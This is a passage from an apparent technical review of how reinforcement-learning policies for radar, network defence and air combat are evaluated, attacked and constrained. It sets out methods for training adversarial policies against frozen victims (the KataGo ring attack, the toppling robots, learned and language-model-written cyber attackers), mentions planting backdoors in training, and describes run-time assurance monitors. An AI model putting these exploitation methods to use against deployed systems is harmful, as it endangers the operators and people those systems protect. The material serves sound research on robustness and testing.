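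Fast retraining is useful in a war, for the same reason that the Air Force wants to reprogram its jammers faster. But retraining changes the policy, and the agent may then fly differently in situations unrelated to the fault. A hundred test points spread over ten versions of an agent are weaker evidence about the last version than a hundred flown with that version alone. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the X-62A team has said how many flights the final version of any agent made.

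Van Hamersveld and colleagues, by contrast, stopped training once their policy had intercepted the stationary imaginary target. They flew the same network in every later test so that the results would be comparable. They kept it even after finding the error in their physics, though they accepted that a retrained policy would probably have flown better.

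## How performance is measured, and what a win rate leaves out

Researchers measure a policy's strength in several ways, from its score against a scripted opponent to its results against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Tests that are easier to run are usually worse at predicting how the policy would do against an enemy who studies it.

### Scores against scripted opponents

A scripted opponent takes few resources to run and behaves the same way in every laboratory, so different groups can compare their scores. A good score shows that the policy can beat that script, but the policy may do much worse against another one.

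McFadden and colleagues compared three defenders in MiniCAGE, a fast replica of CAGE Challenge 2. They trained one against the B-line attacker, one against Meander and one against a mixture of the two. A perfect score is 0.

| Defender trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Score against the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
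| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

In a test against B-line alone, the B-line specialist would score −19.0, the best score in the table, but it lost more than five times as many points against Meander.

Averaging over both attackers hides this weakness. The average scores of the B-line specialist and the defender trained on the mixture differ by much less than the margin of error. But an intruder who knew about the specialist's weakness would behave like Meander, so each defender's worst score matters more than its average. Although the Meander specialist has the lowest average, its worst score ties with that of the defender trained on the mixture.

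### Round-robin win rates

In a round robin, every policy plays every other one, so the result no longer depends on a single scripted opponent. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) ran one between eleven programs that play competitive Pokémon, a video game in which both players choose their moves at the same time and some information is hidden. Each pair played 100 games. The table shows how many the program in each row won against four of the entrants. Double oracle is a forerunner of PSRO.

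| | Fictitious play | Fictitious play, after first imitating people | Double oracle | Hand-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious play | – | 83 | 38 | 60 |
| Fictitious play, after first imitating people | 17 | – | 83 | 78 |
| Double oracle | 62 | 17 | – | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | 40 | 22 | 100 | – |

The three learned programs beat each other in a circle, with each one beating one of the others and losing to the other. Double oracle also beat plain fictitious play, yet lost all 100 games to hand-written rules that plain fictitious play usually beat. The circular pattern weakened when the researchers trained programs to play with more teams.

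With results like these, the ranking depends on which programs are included. Over all ten opponents, the program that began by imitating people won 75.7% of its games, the highest rate of any program, and plain fictitious play won 72.8%. When only the six programs trained by reinforcement learning are counted, plain fictitious play comes first with 66.4%, and the program that began by imitating people falls to 58.0%. It led overall because it beat weak programs more reliably.

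### Elo ratings

An Elo rating condenses all of a player's results into one number, $R$. The difference between two ratings gives the predicted probability that A beats B:

$$\hat{p}_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal Elo ratings predict an even match, and a lead of 241 points predicts an 80% chance of winning. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number.

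Suppose that A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. Elo ratings can't represent this, because A would have to be rated 241 points above B, B 241 above C, and C 241 above A. Each agent wins half its matches overall, so all three end up with equal ratings. Those ratings predict an even match for every pair, when the true odds are four to one.

Adding a copy of B makes the prediction worse, because A then has two opponents it usually beats and C has two it usually loses to. If every pair plays equally often, A's rating settles about 53 points above the ratings of the two Bs, and C's about 53 points below them. The formula then predicts that A has a 65% chance of beating C, although C actually beats A 80% of the time.

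Training leagues contain many near-copies because they store successive versions of the same policy. Match selection can also affect ratings. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when results don't fit the Elo formula, long-run ratings depend on how often each pair plays. APL's Coliseum picked highly rated agents more often as opponents, which could shift the ratings.

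*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II among the games where people have observed these circles. Balduzzi and colleagues found one among three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

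Elo can also mispredict results when no agents beat each other in a circle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The first two results correspond to Elo leads of 35 and 14 points, which together would give A only a 57% chance against C.

Even when the results fit the formula, a rating is relative to the pool of players used to calculate it, so the same rating in two leagues could mean quite different levels of skill. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026), a movement controller learned by playing tag in simulation against a league of stored opponents. Its rating rose steeply for about 5,000 rounds of training and then stayed near 1,200, on a scale where an untrained policy was rated 0. The league kept producing new strategies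 after that, but later versions were no longer consistently stronger than earlier ones.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose scoring each policy against an equilibrium mixture of the whole pool. In the circle with the extra B, that mixture gives A and C a third each and splits the last third between the two Bs. All four agents then score 50%, so adding the copy doesn't change the scores. One number per agent still can't show who beats whom, so researchers should publish the full table of results alongside any rating.

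### Matches against human experts

A human expert can try things that no script contains and can learn during a match. But experts' time is scarce, so these matches are usually short.

Falco and PHANG-MAN each beat a human pilot 5–0. If an agent's true chance of winning each fight is $p$, and the fights are independent, it wins five in a row with probability $p^5$. The usual 95% confidence interval excludes any value of $p$ that would produce a result this good less than 2.5% of the time. The lowest value it keeps is therefore

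$$p = 0.025^{1/5} \approx 0.48$$

Five straight wins are compatible with an agent that loses slightly more often than it wins. Ten straight wins would raise the lower limit on the true win rate to 69%, and about 35 would raise it to 90%. Falco's 16–4 record against PHANG-MAN is compatible with a true win rate from 56% to 94%.

Falco's five fights weren't independent, because it met the same pilot each time. The pilot lasted longer with each fight, so Falco's chance of winning may have been falling. Five fights against one pilot also can't show how much pilots differ. Fighting five pilots once each would have been more informative.

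Angliss and colleagues tested their highest-rated single-team program against people. It won all five matches against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one. Two wins in five are compatible with a true win rate from 5% to 85%, which overlaps widely with the range for five wins in five, so these ten matches alone can't establish that the program's true win rate is lower against the advanced player. The program also won some matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships.

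The players' comments are more useful than the scores, because a short match can end before the human has found the program's weakness. The players found the program very strong at first, but said that it played worse in certain situations and that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games. Falco's one known loss to a person, the video-game player Ace, also came after Falco had won several games.

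### Training an opponent to find the worst case

In all of these tests, somebody picked the opponent, whereas exploitability, defined in the first section, depends on the most damaging opponent possible. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates it exactly for their five test games in under two minutes on an ordinary computer. Larger games have too many lines of play to search, so researchers freeze the policy, train an opponent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning (an *approximate best response*), and have the two play many games. When comparing several policies, *Reinforcement Learning* recommends training every opponent with the same algorithm and settings.

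The result is only a lower bound on exploitability. If $\hat{\nu}$ is the opponent that training produced, then

$$V^{\mu^*,\nu^*} - V^{\mu,\hat{\nu}} \;\le\; V^{\mu^*,\nu^*} - \min_{\nu} V^{\mu,\nu}$$

because no opponent can push the policy's score below its minimum. The coin-tossing radar from the first section has an exploitability of 0.075, which a jammer reveals by always covering frequency A. If training stops at a jammer that covers A only 80% of the time, the radar averages 0.34. The estimate is then 0.375 − 0.34 = 0.035, less than half the true figure.

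If an opponent trained against a policy wins more matches than chance would explain, the policy has a weakness. If the opponent fails, the policy may be strong or the opponent may have been poorly trained.

A search for a player's weaknesses can underestimate how exploitable that player is. Timbers and colleagues tested their method, which combines reinforcement learning with search, on poker strategies so simple that they already knew the true exploitability. The method found 98.9% of the exploitability of a player who acts at random, but only 69% for one who always calls.

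They compared it with *local best response*, a poker method that needs less computation. *OpenHoldem* (2020) explains that this method looks only one action ahead and assumes both players will just check or call afterwards. It reached 64.6% against the random player and 99.1% against the player who always calls, which is the behaviour it assumes. Either method alone would have badly underestimated the weakness of one of these players.

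Timbers and colleagues also trained opponents against a chess program at different stages of its training. These opponents could beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. The researchers believe the opponents never won a game against the later versions and so had no reward to learn from. Yet the finished program could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, above level 5, so stronger opponents did exist.

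Angliss and colleagues avoided this problem by starting their opponents from a policy that imitated human players. They trained one opponent against the highest-rated program in each of four settings, with 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams. After 3 million steps, each opponent was winning about 100% of its games. The programs they defeated included the one that had beaten the intermediate player 5–0.

Ordinary matches could easily have missed these weaknesses. In limit hold'em poker, where exploitability can be calculated exactly, *DeepStack* (2017) reports no discernible relationship between how exploitable programs were and how well they did against each other.

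Exploitability is also an incomplete measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a chess program that loses to one brilliant line of play is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to beat the policy. A policy with low exploitability may also win little against weak opponents. In Leduc poker, their near-equilibrium policy won only 30% of what it could have taken from a poorly trained opponent. A policy that may face both weak and strong enemies therefore needs to be tested for exploitability and for how well it does against weak opponents.

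Exploitability also takes a lot of computation to measure. Each of Timbers and colleagues' large experiments used 68 of Google's AI chips for a day. Researchers in radar jamming and network defence have made the measurement practical by simplifying the game. Li and colleagues could plot exploitability because their radar game has only four pulses and three frequencies. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) judges network defenders by how close they come to an equilibrium, in a model where each side's only choice is when to act. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), Hammar and Stadler evaluate strategies learned this way on a virtual copy of a network. The public accounts of the AlphaDogfight Trials and the later flight tests give no estimate of exploitability.

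### Eleven pitfalls in security research

All of these measures are reliable only if the researchers trained and tested the policy properly. McFadden and colleagues checked this in their review of 66 security papers published between 2018 and 2025. They started with 1,603 papers and kept only those from leading venues or with many citations, so the failures they found are in prominent work. Two reviewers assessed every paper separately and agreed on 81.5% of their initial judgements. If the evidence was unclear, they chose the milder verdict.

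| Pitfall | Papers with a clear case | Papers with a partial case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear description of the states, actions, rewards or transitions | 4 | 35 |
| Incorrect model of the security task | 17 | 6 |
| No allowance for hidden information | 20 | 20 |
| Missing training settings | 21 | 24 |
| No analysis of how results vary between training runs | 38 | 6 |
| No demonstration that training had levelled off | 28 | 19 |
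| No case for using this method over simpler ones | 8 | 21 |
| No evidence that gains came from the learned policy | 15 | 18 |
| Oversimplified test environment | 12 | 15 |
| Assumptions that would fail in practice | 10 | 9 |
| No allowance for changing conditions | 23 | 13 |

Every paper had at least two pitfalls. The average was 5.8 including partial cases, and about three counting only the clear ones.

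The researchers reported no repeated training runs in 57.6% of the papers. Training involves a lot of chance, from the network's initial parameters to the actions it tries, so a single good policy may be a lucky one. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Playing more games with one trained policy doesn't solve this problem, because it only measures that policy more precisely.

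In 71.2% of the papers, the researchers did not fully show that the policy had stopped changing before they ended training. Comparing algorithms too early could favour one that learns quickly over one that would eventually do better. McFadden and colleagues illustrate this with four versions of PPO, each trained 20 times in MiniCAGE. After 2.5 million steps, two versions had roughly levelled off and two were still improving.

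An easy test can hide a difference between agents. Researchers trained two agents to find websites vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a site's input. The first agent trained on sites with and without filters against these attacks, and the second only on sites without them. On unfiltered test sites, they found 88.5% and 88.7% of the vulnerabilities, respectively. On filtered sites, the first found 41.1% and the second 29.8%.

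In another experiment, agents edited a record of a malicious program's behaviour until a detector accepted it as harmless. Choosing edits at random also worked quite well, so much of the trained agents' success came from the edits available to them. Without the random comparison, that success would have been credited to learning.

The deployment experiments changed which side moves first in MiniCAGE. A defender trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 in that order, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained to move second dropped only from −15.8 to −21.0 when the order was reversed. A policy that depends as much on turn order as the first defender's has learned something false about its task. The paper is inconsistent about the original order, with Blue (the defender) moving first in the main text and Red (the attacker) moving first in the appendix.

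In a test on another kind of website attack, the agent's success rate rose from 75.2% to 85.3% over 20 runs when it had a more precise description of its own input. McFadden and colleagues call such improvements significant, but the 95% ranges overlap (59.4–90.9% and 76.7–94.0%), so this one could be chance.

### What carries over to radar and air combat

Only seven of the 66 papers covered autonomous network defence, and the review excluded systems with several learning agents. Its percentages therefore can't be applied directly to radar or air combat, but many of the same mistakes are possible there.

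Radar researchers have the least reason to skip repeated runs, because their simulators are fast. Li and colleagues nevertheless reported only one number per method. Turn order matters in radar too, so a policy trained against a jammer that chooses its action before the pulse arrives should also be tested against one that intercepts the pulse before choosing.

Repeating a training run for air combat takes a lot of computing time. One of PHANG-MAN's low-level policies took up to a month to train, so 20 runs would need 20 machines for a month or one machine for well over a year. Nobody would fly all 20 policies, but a developer could test them all in a simulator, fly one, and report how typical it was of the 20.

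For most flown agents, outsiders can't check whether the developers did anything of this kind. Fortune (2024) reports that the US Air Force trains its agents in classified simulators and shielded buildings. According to New Atlas, Lockheed Martin said the agent in its infrared intercepts used classified sensor data. The simulator and the observations can therefore be secret, as well as the scores.

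The main aim of the 2023 dogfights was safe testing, and DARPA said, according to Breaking Defense, that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. But outsiders don't have the win-loss record, the number of fights or the starting positions, so they can't estimate the AI's win rate even within a wide range, as they can from Falco's five wins.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. To measure exploitability, a tester needs to play against a frozen policy many times, and an enemy with the same access could train an opponent to beat it. Evaluators with security clearance could measure exploitability without making the policy public.

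Developers could probably also disclose, without revealing much, how many training runs they made, how many engagements they counted, and whether anyone had trained an opponent against the final policy. At present they mostly announce selected successes. The results they withhold may still be good, since developers also have reason to conceal a very good agent.

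## How an opponent can find and use a policy's weaknesses

A tester estimates a policy's exploitability by freezing the policy and training an opponent to beat it. An enemy with a copy of the policy can do the same to win. Researchers call an opponent trained this way an *adversarial policy*.

### Training against a frozen policy

While the victim's policy stays frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary one-player problem, so a standard algorithm such as PPO can search for whatever makes the victim lose. The attacker is rewarded only for beating this one victim, not for playing well in general, so it may beat a world-class program but lose to a beginner.

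To find a policy's weaknesses, the attacker needs to play against the victim many times and see how it responds. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the victim's neural network, and it can only make moves that are open to any opponent.

An attacker needs more access to tamper with the victim's sensors, because they have to change the data before it reaches the policy. Some versions of this attack also use the policy's network to calculate the most harmful change. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) credits Huang and colleagues with first showing that deep reinforcement learning policies are vulnerable to such attacks. To corrupt the training, an attacker needs earlier access, to the developer's data, simulator or software. They can then plant a backdoor that makes the policy misbehave when a chosen signal appears.

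These distinctions are less clear in radar, because a jammer's purpose is to change what the radar receives. But a jammer can do this only by transmitting, while someone who tampers with the radar's software could change any number in its input.

### Robots that win by falling over

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tests the method on contests between simulated robots. In one, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained by self-play against older versions of the blocker. The researchers then stopped the runner's training and used PPO to train a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. Training one such attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

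The new blocker never learned to stand up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. This blocker won 86% of its contests, compared with 47% for a normal one.

A blocker that moved at random and one that did nothing each won less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to confuse the runner. The researchers then hid the blocker from the runner by always reporting the same typical position for it. The blinded runner won 99% of its contests against the adversarial blocker, which showed that the attack had depended on what the runner saw.

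The method worked less well when the attacker had less freedom. A robot loses a sumo contest if it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of contests, but against two other victims the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents. It also did much worse in a version with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a policy is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of the numbers the policy observes. Another possible explanation is that four-legged robots are harder to topple.

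### KataGo and the ring of stones

The robots were not especially good at their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether better players would be safe, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by self-play, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. When it examines 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

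The researchers' attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games too early, and this attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games.

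Researchers repeated the attack on the patched version of KataGo and got a very different attacker. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Both this attacker and the earlier one lose to human amateurs.

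Longer searches helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when searching 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions where this attack was under way. A later version won all 50 games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move.

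Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, and new attackers beat all of them. The first defence was KataGo's own continued training on examples of the attack. The second alternated between training an attacker and training a defender, for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness.

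| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice on examples of the attack, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same, against the last attacker in the sequence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

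The attacker in the first row found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot safely take one back. The other four attackers used variations on the ring. A person who has learned to defend against one variation can easily handle the rest, but the programs could not.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computing as the defender, but its win rate fell to 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack took fairly little computing.

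Changing the network didn't remove the weakness, so the suspected cause is self-play. A program that practises only against itself meets an opponent with the same weaknesses, and neither side learns to exploit them. Many of the policies for the military contests also train by self-play, though some train against a wider range of opponents.

### Learned attackers against network defenders

Network researchers usually test defenders against scripted attackers. In *The Art of Digital Deception*, Meijer (2024) instead trained an attacker against a frozen defender in CAGE Challenge 2. The defender was a PPO policy trained for 4 million steps against the B-line and Meander scripts, on a network with simulated legitimate users.

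At first the attacker couldn't learn which actions were valid because the defender kept undoing its progress. So Meijer trained it for 600,000 steps against a defender that only watched, and then for 2 million steps against the real one. The table shows the results of 1,000 games against each attacker, each lasting 100 steps.

| Attacker | Games in which it gained root access to the operational server | Games in which the defender prevented any disruption of that server | Defender's average reward |
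| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meander | 0.0% | 100.0% | −27.5 |
| B-line | 0.5% | 99.7% | −23.4 |
| Learned attacker | 99.7% | 59.4% | −119.3 |

When Meijer extended the games to 150 steps, the defender prevented disruption in only 49.4% of them. Real intruders have no fixed deadline, so results from the shorter games probably overstate how well the defender would do against them.

The learned attacker sometimes returned to machines it no longer needed, which drew the defender away from the important servers. Meijer found it hard to tell whether some of the attacker's odd moves were deception or incomplete learning. About 7% of the attacker's actions were invalid.

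It is also unclear how much of the learned attacker's success came from flaws peculiar to this defender. The attacker may just have been better than two simple scripts. Testing it against other defenders would help to separate these explanations, but Meijer leaves that for future work. Meijer had also raised the penalty for restoring a machine from 1 point to 5, to stop the defender from doing so constantly. Restoring the operational server at the last moment often saved the defender, so the higher penalty may have made it easier to beat.

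By 2026, language models could write the attacks. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model summarises the records of earlier games, a second plans a new strategy, and a third turns the plan into a program that plays a whole game. Only the planner learns, and it learns from how well the resulting programs do against the frozen defender. With 7 billion parameters, it did better than much larger models without this training.

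The attackers increased the losses of four defenders in CAGE Challenge 4 by an average of 628% compared with the standard scripted attacker, an increase that would turn a loss of 100 points into 728. In the Cyberwheel simulator, they reduced the defender's reward by more than 99%.

Much of the 628% could come from the attackers doing more damage per step, so these figures alone don't show that they found flaws in what the defenders had learned. The more destructive hand-written script described in the section on network defence made two defenders' losses about six times as large without being trained against them. The better evidence of adaptation is that Trident's attackers learned to avoid decoys, even though they weren't allowed to look up which machines were decoys.

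*Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes RedSwitch, an attacker built by Potteiger and colleagues. It begins as Meander and changes to B-line after a random number of steps. This kind of attacker could mislead a defender's selector.

### Radar and air combat

Li and colleagues also trained jammers against frozen radars, but those radars followed scripts, so the results show only that a jammer can learn to exploit a simple rule. In a game with three frequencies, there are few situations in which a flaw in a learned radar policy could go unnoticed, and researchers can calculate the policy's exploitability. A repeater jammer that creates false targets controls much more of what the radar observes. If Gleave and colleagues are right about why their attacks worked, a learned radar would be more vulnerable to that jammer.

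*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an adversary that takes away some of the victim's possible actions, much as a jammer makes a frequency useless by filling it with noise. The victims were self-play agents in poker and other small games. A trained adversary had 2.2 times the effect of removing actions at random in a version of Leduc poker with 50 situations, and 4.8 times the effect in a version with 5,531. Longer training did not help the victims recover. A real jammer, though, has limited power and can't be sure which frequencies the radar most needs.

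In air combat, PHANG-MAN lost heavily to Falco even though it had practised against imitations of rival teams' agents, so either the imitations were poor or practising against them was not enough. An opponent with a real copy of PHANG-MAN could probably have quickly found weaknesses such as its habit of breaking off its attack at 800 feet.

But a strategy that works against only one policy is dangerous in air combat. The programs that beat KataGo lose to amateurs, and a pilot who tries a similar trick against the wrong opponent could be shot down. The pilot therefore has to know which policy is flying the other aircraft, and that no human is about to take over.

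### Could a real enemy get enough practice?

An obvious objection to all this evidence is that a real enemy can't play so many practice games. Meijer's attacker played at least 20,000 games against the frozen defender. If each step took a minute on a live network, those games would take almost four years, and someone would presumably detect the attack in that time. An air force could not stage even a hundred practice fights against an enemy's aircraft. A secret policy is therefore much safer than KataGo, which anyone can download and practise against.

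An enemy might still get hold of a copy. Meijer assumes that the defender is a product on sale, in which case the intruder can buy it too. A captured drone or jammer might contain a working policy, unless its makers encrypted the policy well or arranged for it to erase itself. The copy stays useful as long as the policy stays the same. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a policy and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

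An enemy without a copy of the policy can record its behaviour and train an imitation, called a *surrogate model*, to practise against. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* uses the same approach for defence, learning an attacker's policy from observations. Radar is especially vulnerable because anyone in range can record its pulses. Liu and colleagues' algorithm needed about 2,200 pulses to learn the rule that its hardest simulated jammer followed, though that rule was simple and never changed. Outsiders can learn much less about a fighter's policy, because they see it only in exercises and in combat.

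A surrogate is also least reliable in unusual situations, because recordings mostly cover ordinary ones. The enemy most needs it to be accurate in unusual situations, since the weaknesses in the Go programs appeared in positions that rarely occur in normal play. An attack that works on the surrogate may exploit a mistake in the imitation instead of a flaw in the original.

Some attacks carry over to policies the attacker has never practised against. Wang and colleagues' ring attacker, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs and would normally win no games against such programs. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) tested attacks that change the situation an agent starts in. It also found that transferred attacks were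 weaker than tailored ones but did more harm than random changes.

People used the Go attack against other opponents much more successfully than the attacking program did. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time, without help from a computer. Others used the same idea against several programs, including FineArt. FineArt's code is not public, but they didn't need a copy because it shared a weakness with a program that had already been studied.

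However, these Go programs all learned in much the same way. Two countries' fighter policies, trained in different simulators against different opponents, may share fewer weaknesses.

Secrecy therefore probably protects air combat policies best, since every attempt to probe one risks an aircraft. It protects network defenders least, because an intruder may be able to buy the product and can fail many times with little risk. Radar policies fall in between, because an enemy can safely record a radar's pulses from a distance but can't easily tell whether the radar detected anything.

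### Retraining against known attacks

The most direct defence is to train the policy against the attacker that beat it. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against a mixture of the adversarial blocker and a normal one. The table compares retraining with hiding the blocker from the runner.

| Runner | Wins by the adversarial blocker | Wins by a normal blocker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 86% | 47% |
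| Unable to see the blocker | At most 1% | 78% |
| Retrained against both blockers | About 10% | 57% |

Both defences worked against the original attack but made the runner worse against a normal opponent. A runner retrained against the adversarial blocker alone lost its ability to deal with the normal one. The researchers then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first attacker had, by lying down where the runner would trip over them. Tripping the runner is a more ordinary way to win than confusing it from a distance, so retraining may have removed the runner's weakness to the stranger tactic.

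A narrow rule can weaken a policy less. The patched KataGo, which had a rule to stop it ending games too early, won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both did. It had lost little strength, but the rule protected it against only one trick.

Finding new attacks takes more computing than any other part of repeated retraining. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing. It searches for situations that a fixed policy handles badly, without training an opponent. Developers could use these situations as starting points for further training, as KataGo's developer did with the ring. But a real opponent can exploit them only if it can bring them about.

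### Larger pools, and what a negative score means

A larger pool of training opponents can expose a policy to many kinds of attack before it is used. The opponents also have to use different strategies, because size alone does not guarantee safety. The victim policies in Gleave and colleagues' study were still vulnerable after training against many older versions of their opponents.

BAE Systems, a British defence company, developed a method that trains successive generations of attackers and defenders against each other. Miles describes it in *AI vs. AI*, a poster from the consultancy Frazer-Nash. After training, the method solves the table of results between attackers and defenders for an equilibrium, as PSRO does. The final defence is a mixture of defenders, each played as often as the equilibrium specifies, rather than a single retrained policy.

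The method cut measured exploitability from 39.52 to −12.50 in CAGE Challenge 2 and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 in PrimAITE, another simulator. The simulators score games on different scales, so only the changes are comparable.

Miles defines exploitability as how much Red gains by switching from its current attacks to the best attack that training can find against Blue. Unlike exploitability as defined in the first section, this gain can be negative. At the start, the newly trained attacker scored 39.52 points more than Red's current attacks. At the end, it scored 12.50 points less, so Red would do better not to switch.

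A perfect search would never give a negative exploitability, because it could always return Red's current strategy, for a gain of zero. An imperfect search can, as in the two-frequency radar game. Suppose the jammer already plays its best response to the coin-tossing radar, which holds the radar to 0.30. Training then produces a new jammer that covers frequency A only 80% of the time, and the radar scores 0.34 against it. By Miles's definition, the radar's exploitability is 0.30 − 0.34 = −0.04. Yet against a jammer playing its best response, this radar scores 0.075 less than an equilibrium radar would.

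The −12.50 therefore means only that the search found no better attack, and one may still exist. It is still a real improvement if the search was equally thorough before and after, since the same kind of search found a much better attack at the start. Training more attackers from different starting points and with different algorithms would make the result more convincing. Tseng and colleagues, for example, found their most unusual attack on KataGo by starting from an early version of an attacker instead of the finished one.

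This approach takes a lot of computing because both sides need more training in every new generation. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) try to speed it up with the safe form of reward shaping, which rewards changes in a state's score. They also let several training methods propose new policies in each generation.

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* compared self-play agents with agents trained with a varied set of partners. The agents trained with varied partners resisted attacks much better, but sometimes scored lower when nobody was attacking.

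### Random play and adapting in use

Randomising makes a policy harder to predict, but it can lower the score against a weak opponent. In the two-frequency game, the equilibrium radar scores a quarter less than it could against a jammer that picks its frequency by coin toss.

Choosing actions at random doesn't help if the policy has misunderstood the situation. Gleave and colleagues' victims already drew their actions from learned probabilities, and they still fell over. Choosing at random between several complete policies is more promising, because an attack tuned to one may fail against the others. But the policies need different weaknesses, so a mixture of Go programs that all misjudge the ring would gain very little.

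Tseng and colleagues suggest a policy that keeps learning while an opponent searches for its weaknesses. This would remove the attacker's main advantage, which is that the policy stays the same. But nobody would have tested the policy in its current form, and an opponent could deliberately teach it bad habits. Miles adds that military network defenders will often run where poor connectivity and safety and security rules limit retraining. In air combat, a dogfight may be over before the policy has learned anything useful.

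Developers could instead test several policies in advance and have the system switch to another when the current one starts to lose. Each policy would stay fixed, and ordinary performance would suffer little if the strongest one played first. But the system would have to detect in time that it was losing, and KataGo often rated its chances of winning as high until the move before it lost its ring of stones.

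## Limits placed around a learned policy, and who decides

Retraining a policy can make it harder to beat, but nobody can test it in every situation it may face, so developers also set fixed limits on it. *Run-time assurance* is a separate, simpler system that monitors the policy and takes over when the policy is about to break a limit. It can stop an aircraft from flying into the ground, but it can't determine whether the policy is attacking the right target. People still have to decide how much authority to give the policy, especially over weapons.

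### How run-time assurance works

The X-62A has a set of "safety trips", software that monitors more than 200 limits while an AI agent flies, according to The Air Current. The software has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit, because recovery takes time and space.

A simplified example shows how early. Suppose an aircraft must stay above a height $h_{\text{floor}}$. It is diving at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$, the recovery begins after a delay $\tau$, and the aircraft then pulls out with acceleration $a$. The monitor must step in at or above

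$$h_{\text{trip}} = h_{\text{floor}} + v\,\tau \sin\gamma + \frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{a}$$

The second term is the height lost during the delay, and the third is the height lost in the pull-out. At 250 metres per second, with a one-second delay and a pull-out at about four times the force of gravity, a 30-degree dive needs a margin of about 1,100 feet and a 60-degree dive needs about 3,300 feet. A fixed margin would therefore be either too small for steep dives or larger than necessary for shallow ones.

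When the X-62A gets close to a limit, a safety trip disconnects the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that this can be disconcerting, because at first the situation still seems to be getting worse.

The last step is giving control back to the policy. On the X-62A, people on board can make that decision. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that two pilots on board during the early flights switched between agents to evaluate them. An uncrewed aircraft may need an automatic rule, which must return control at a height well above the one where it takes control away. If the two heights were the same, the policy could dive again at once, and control could pass back and forth many times.

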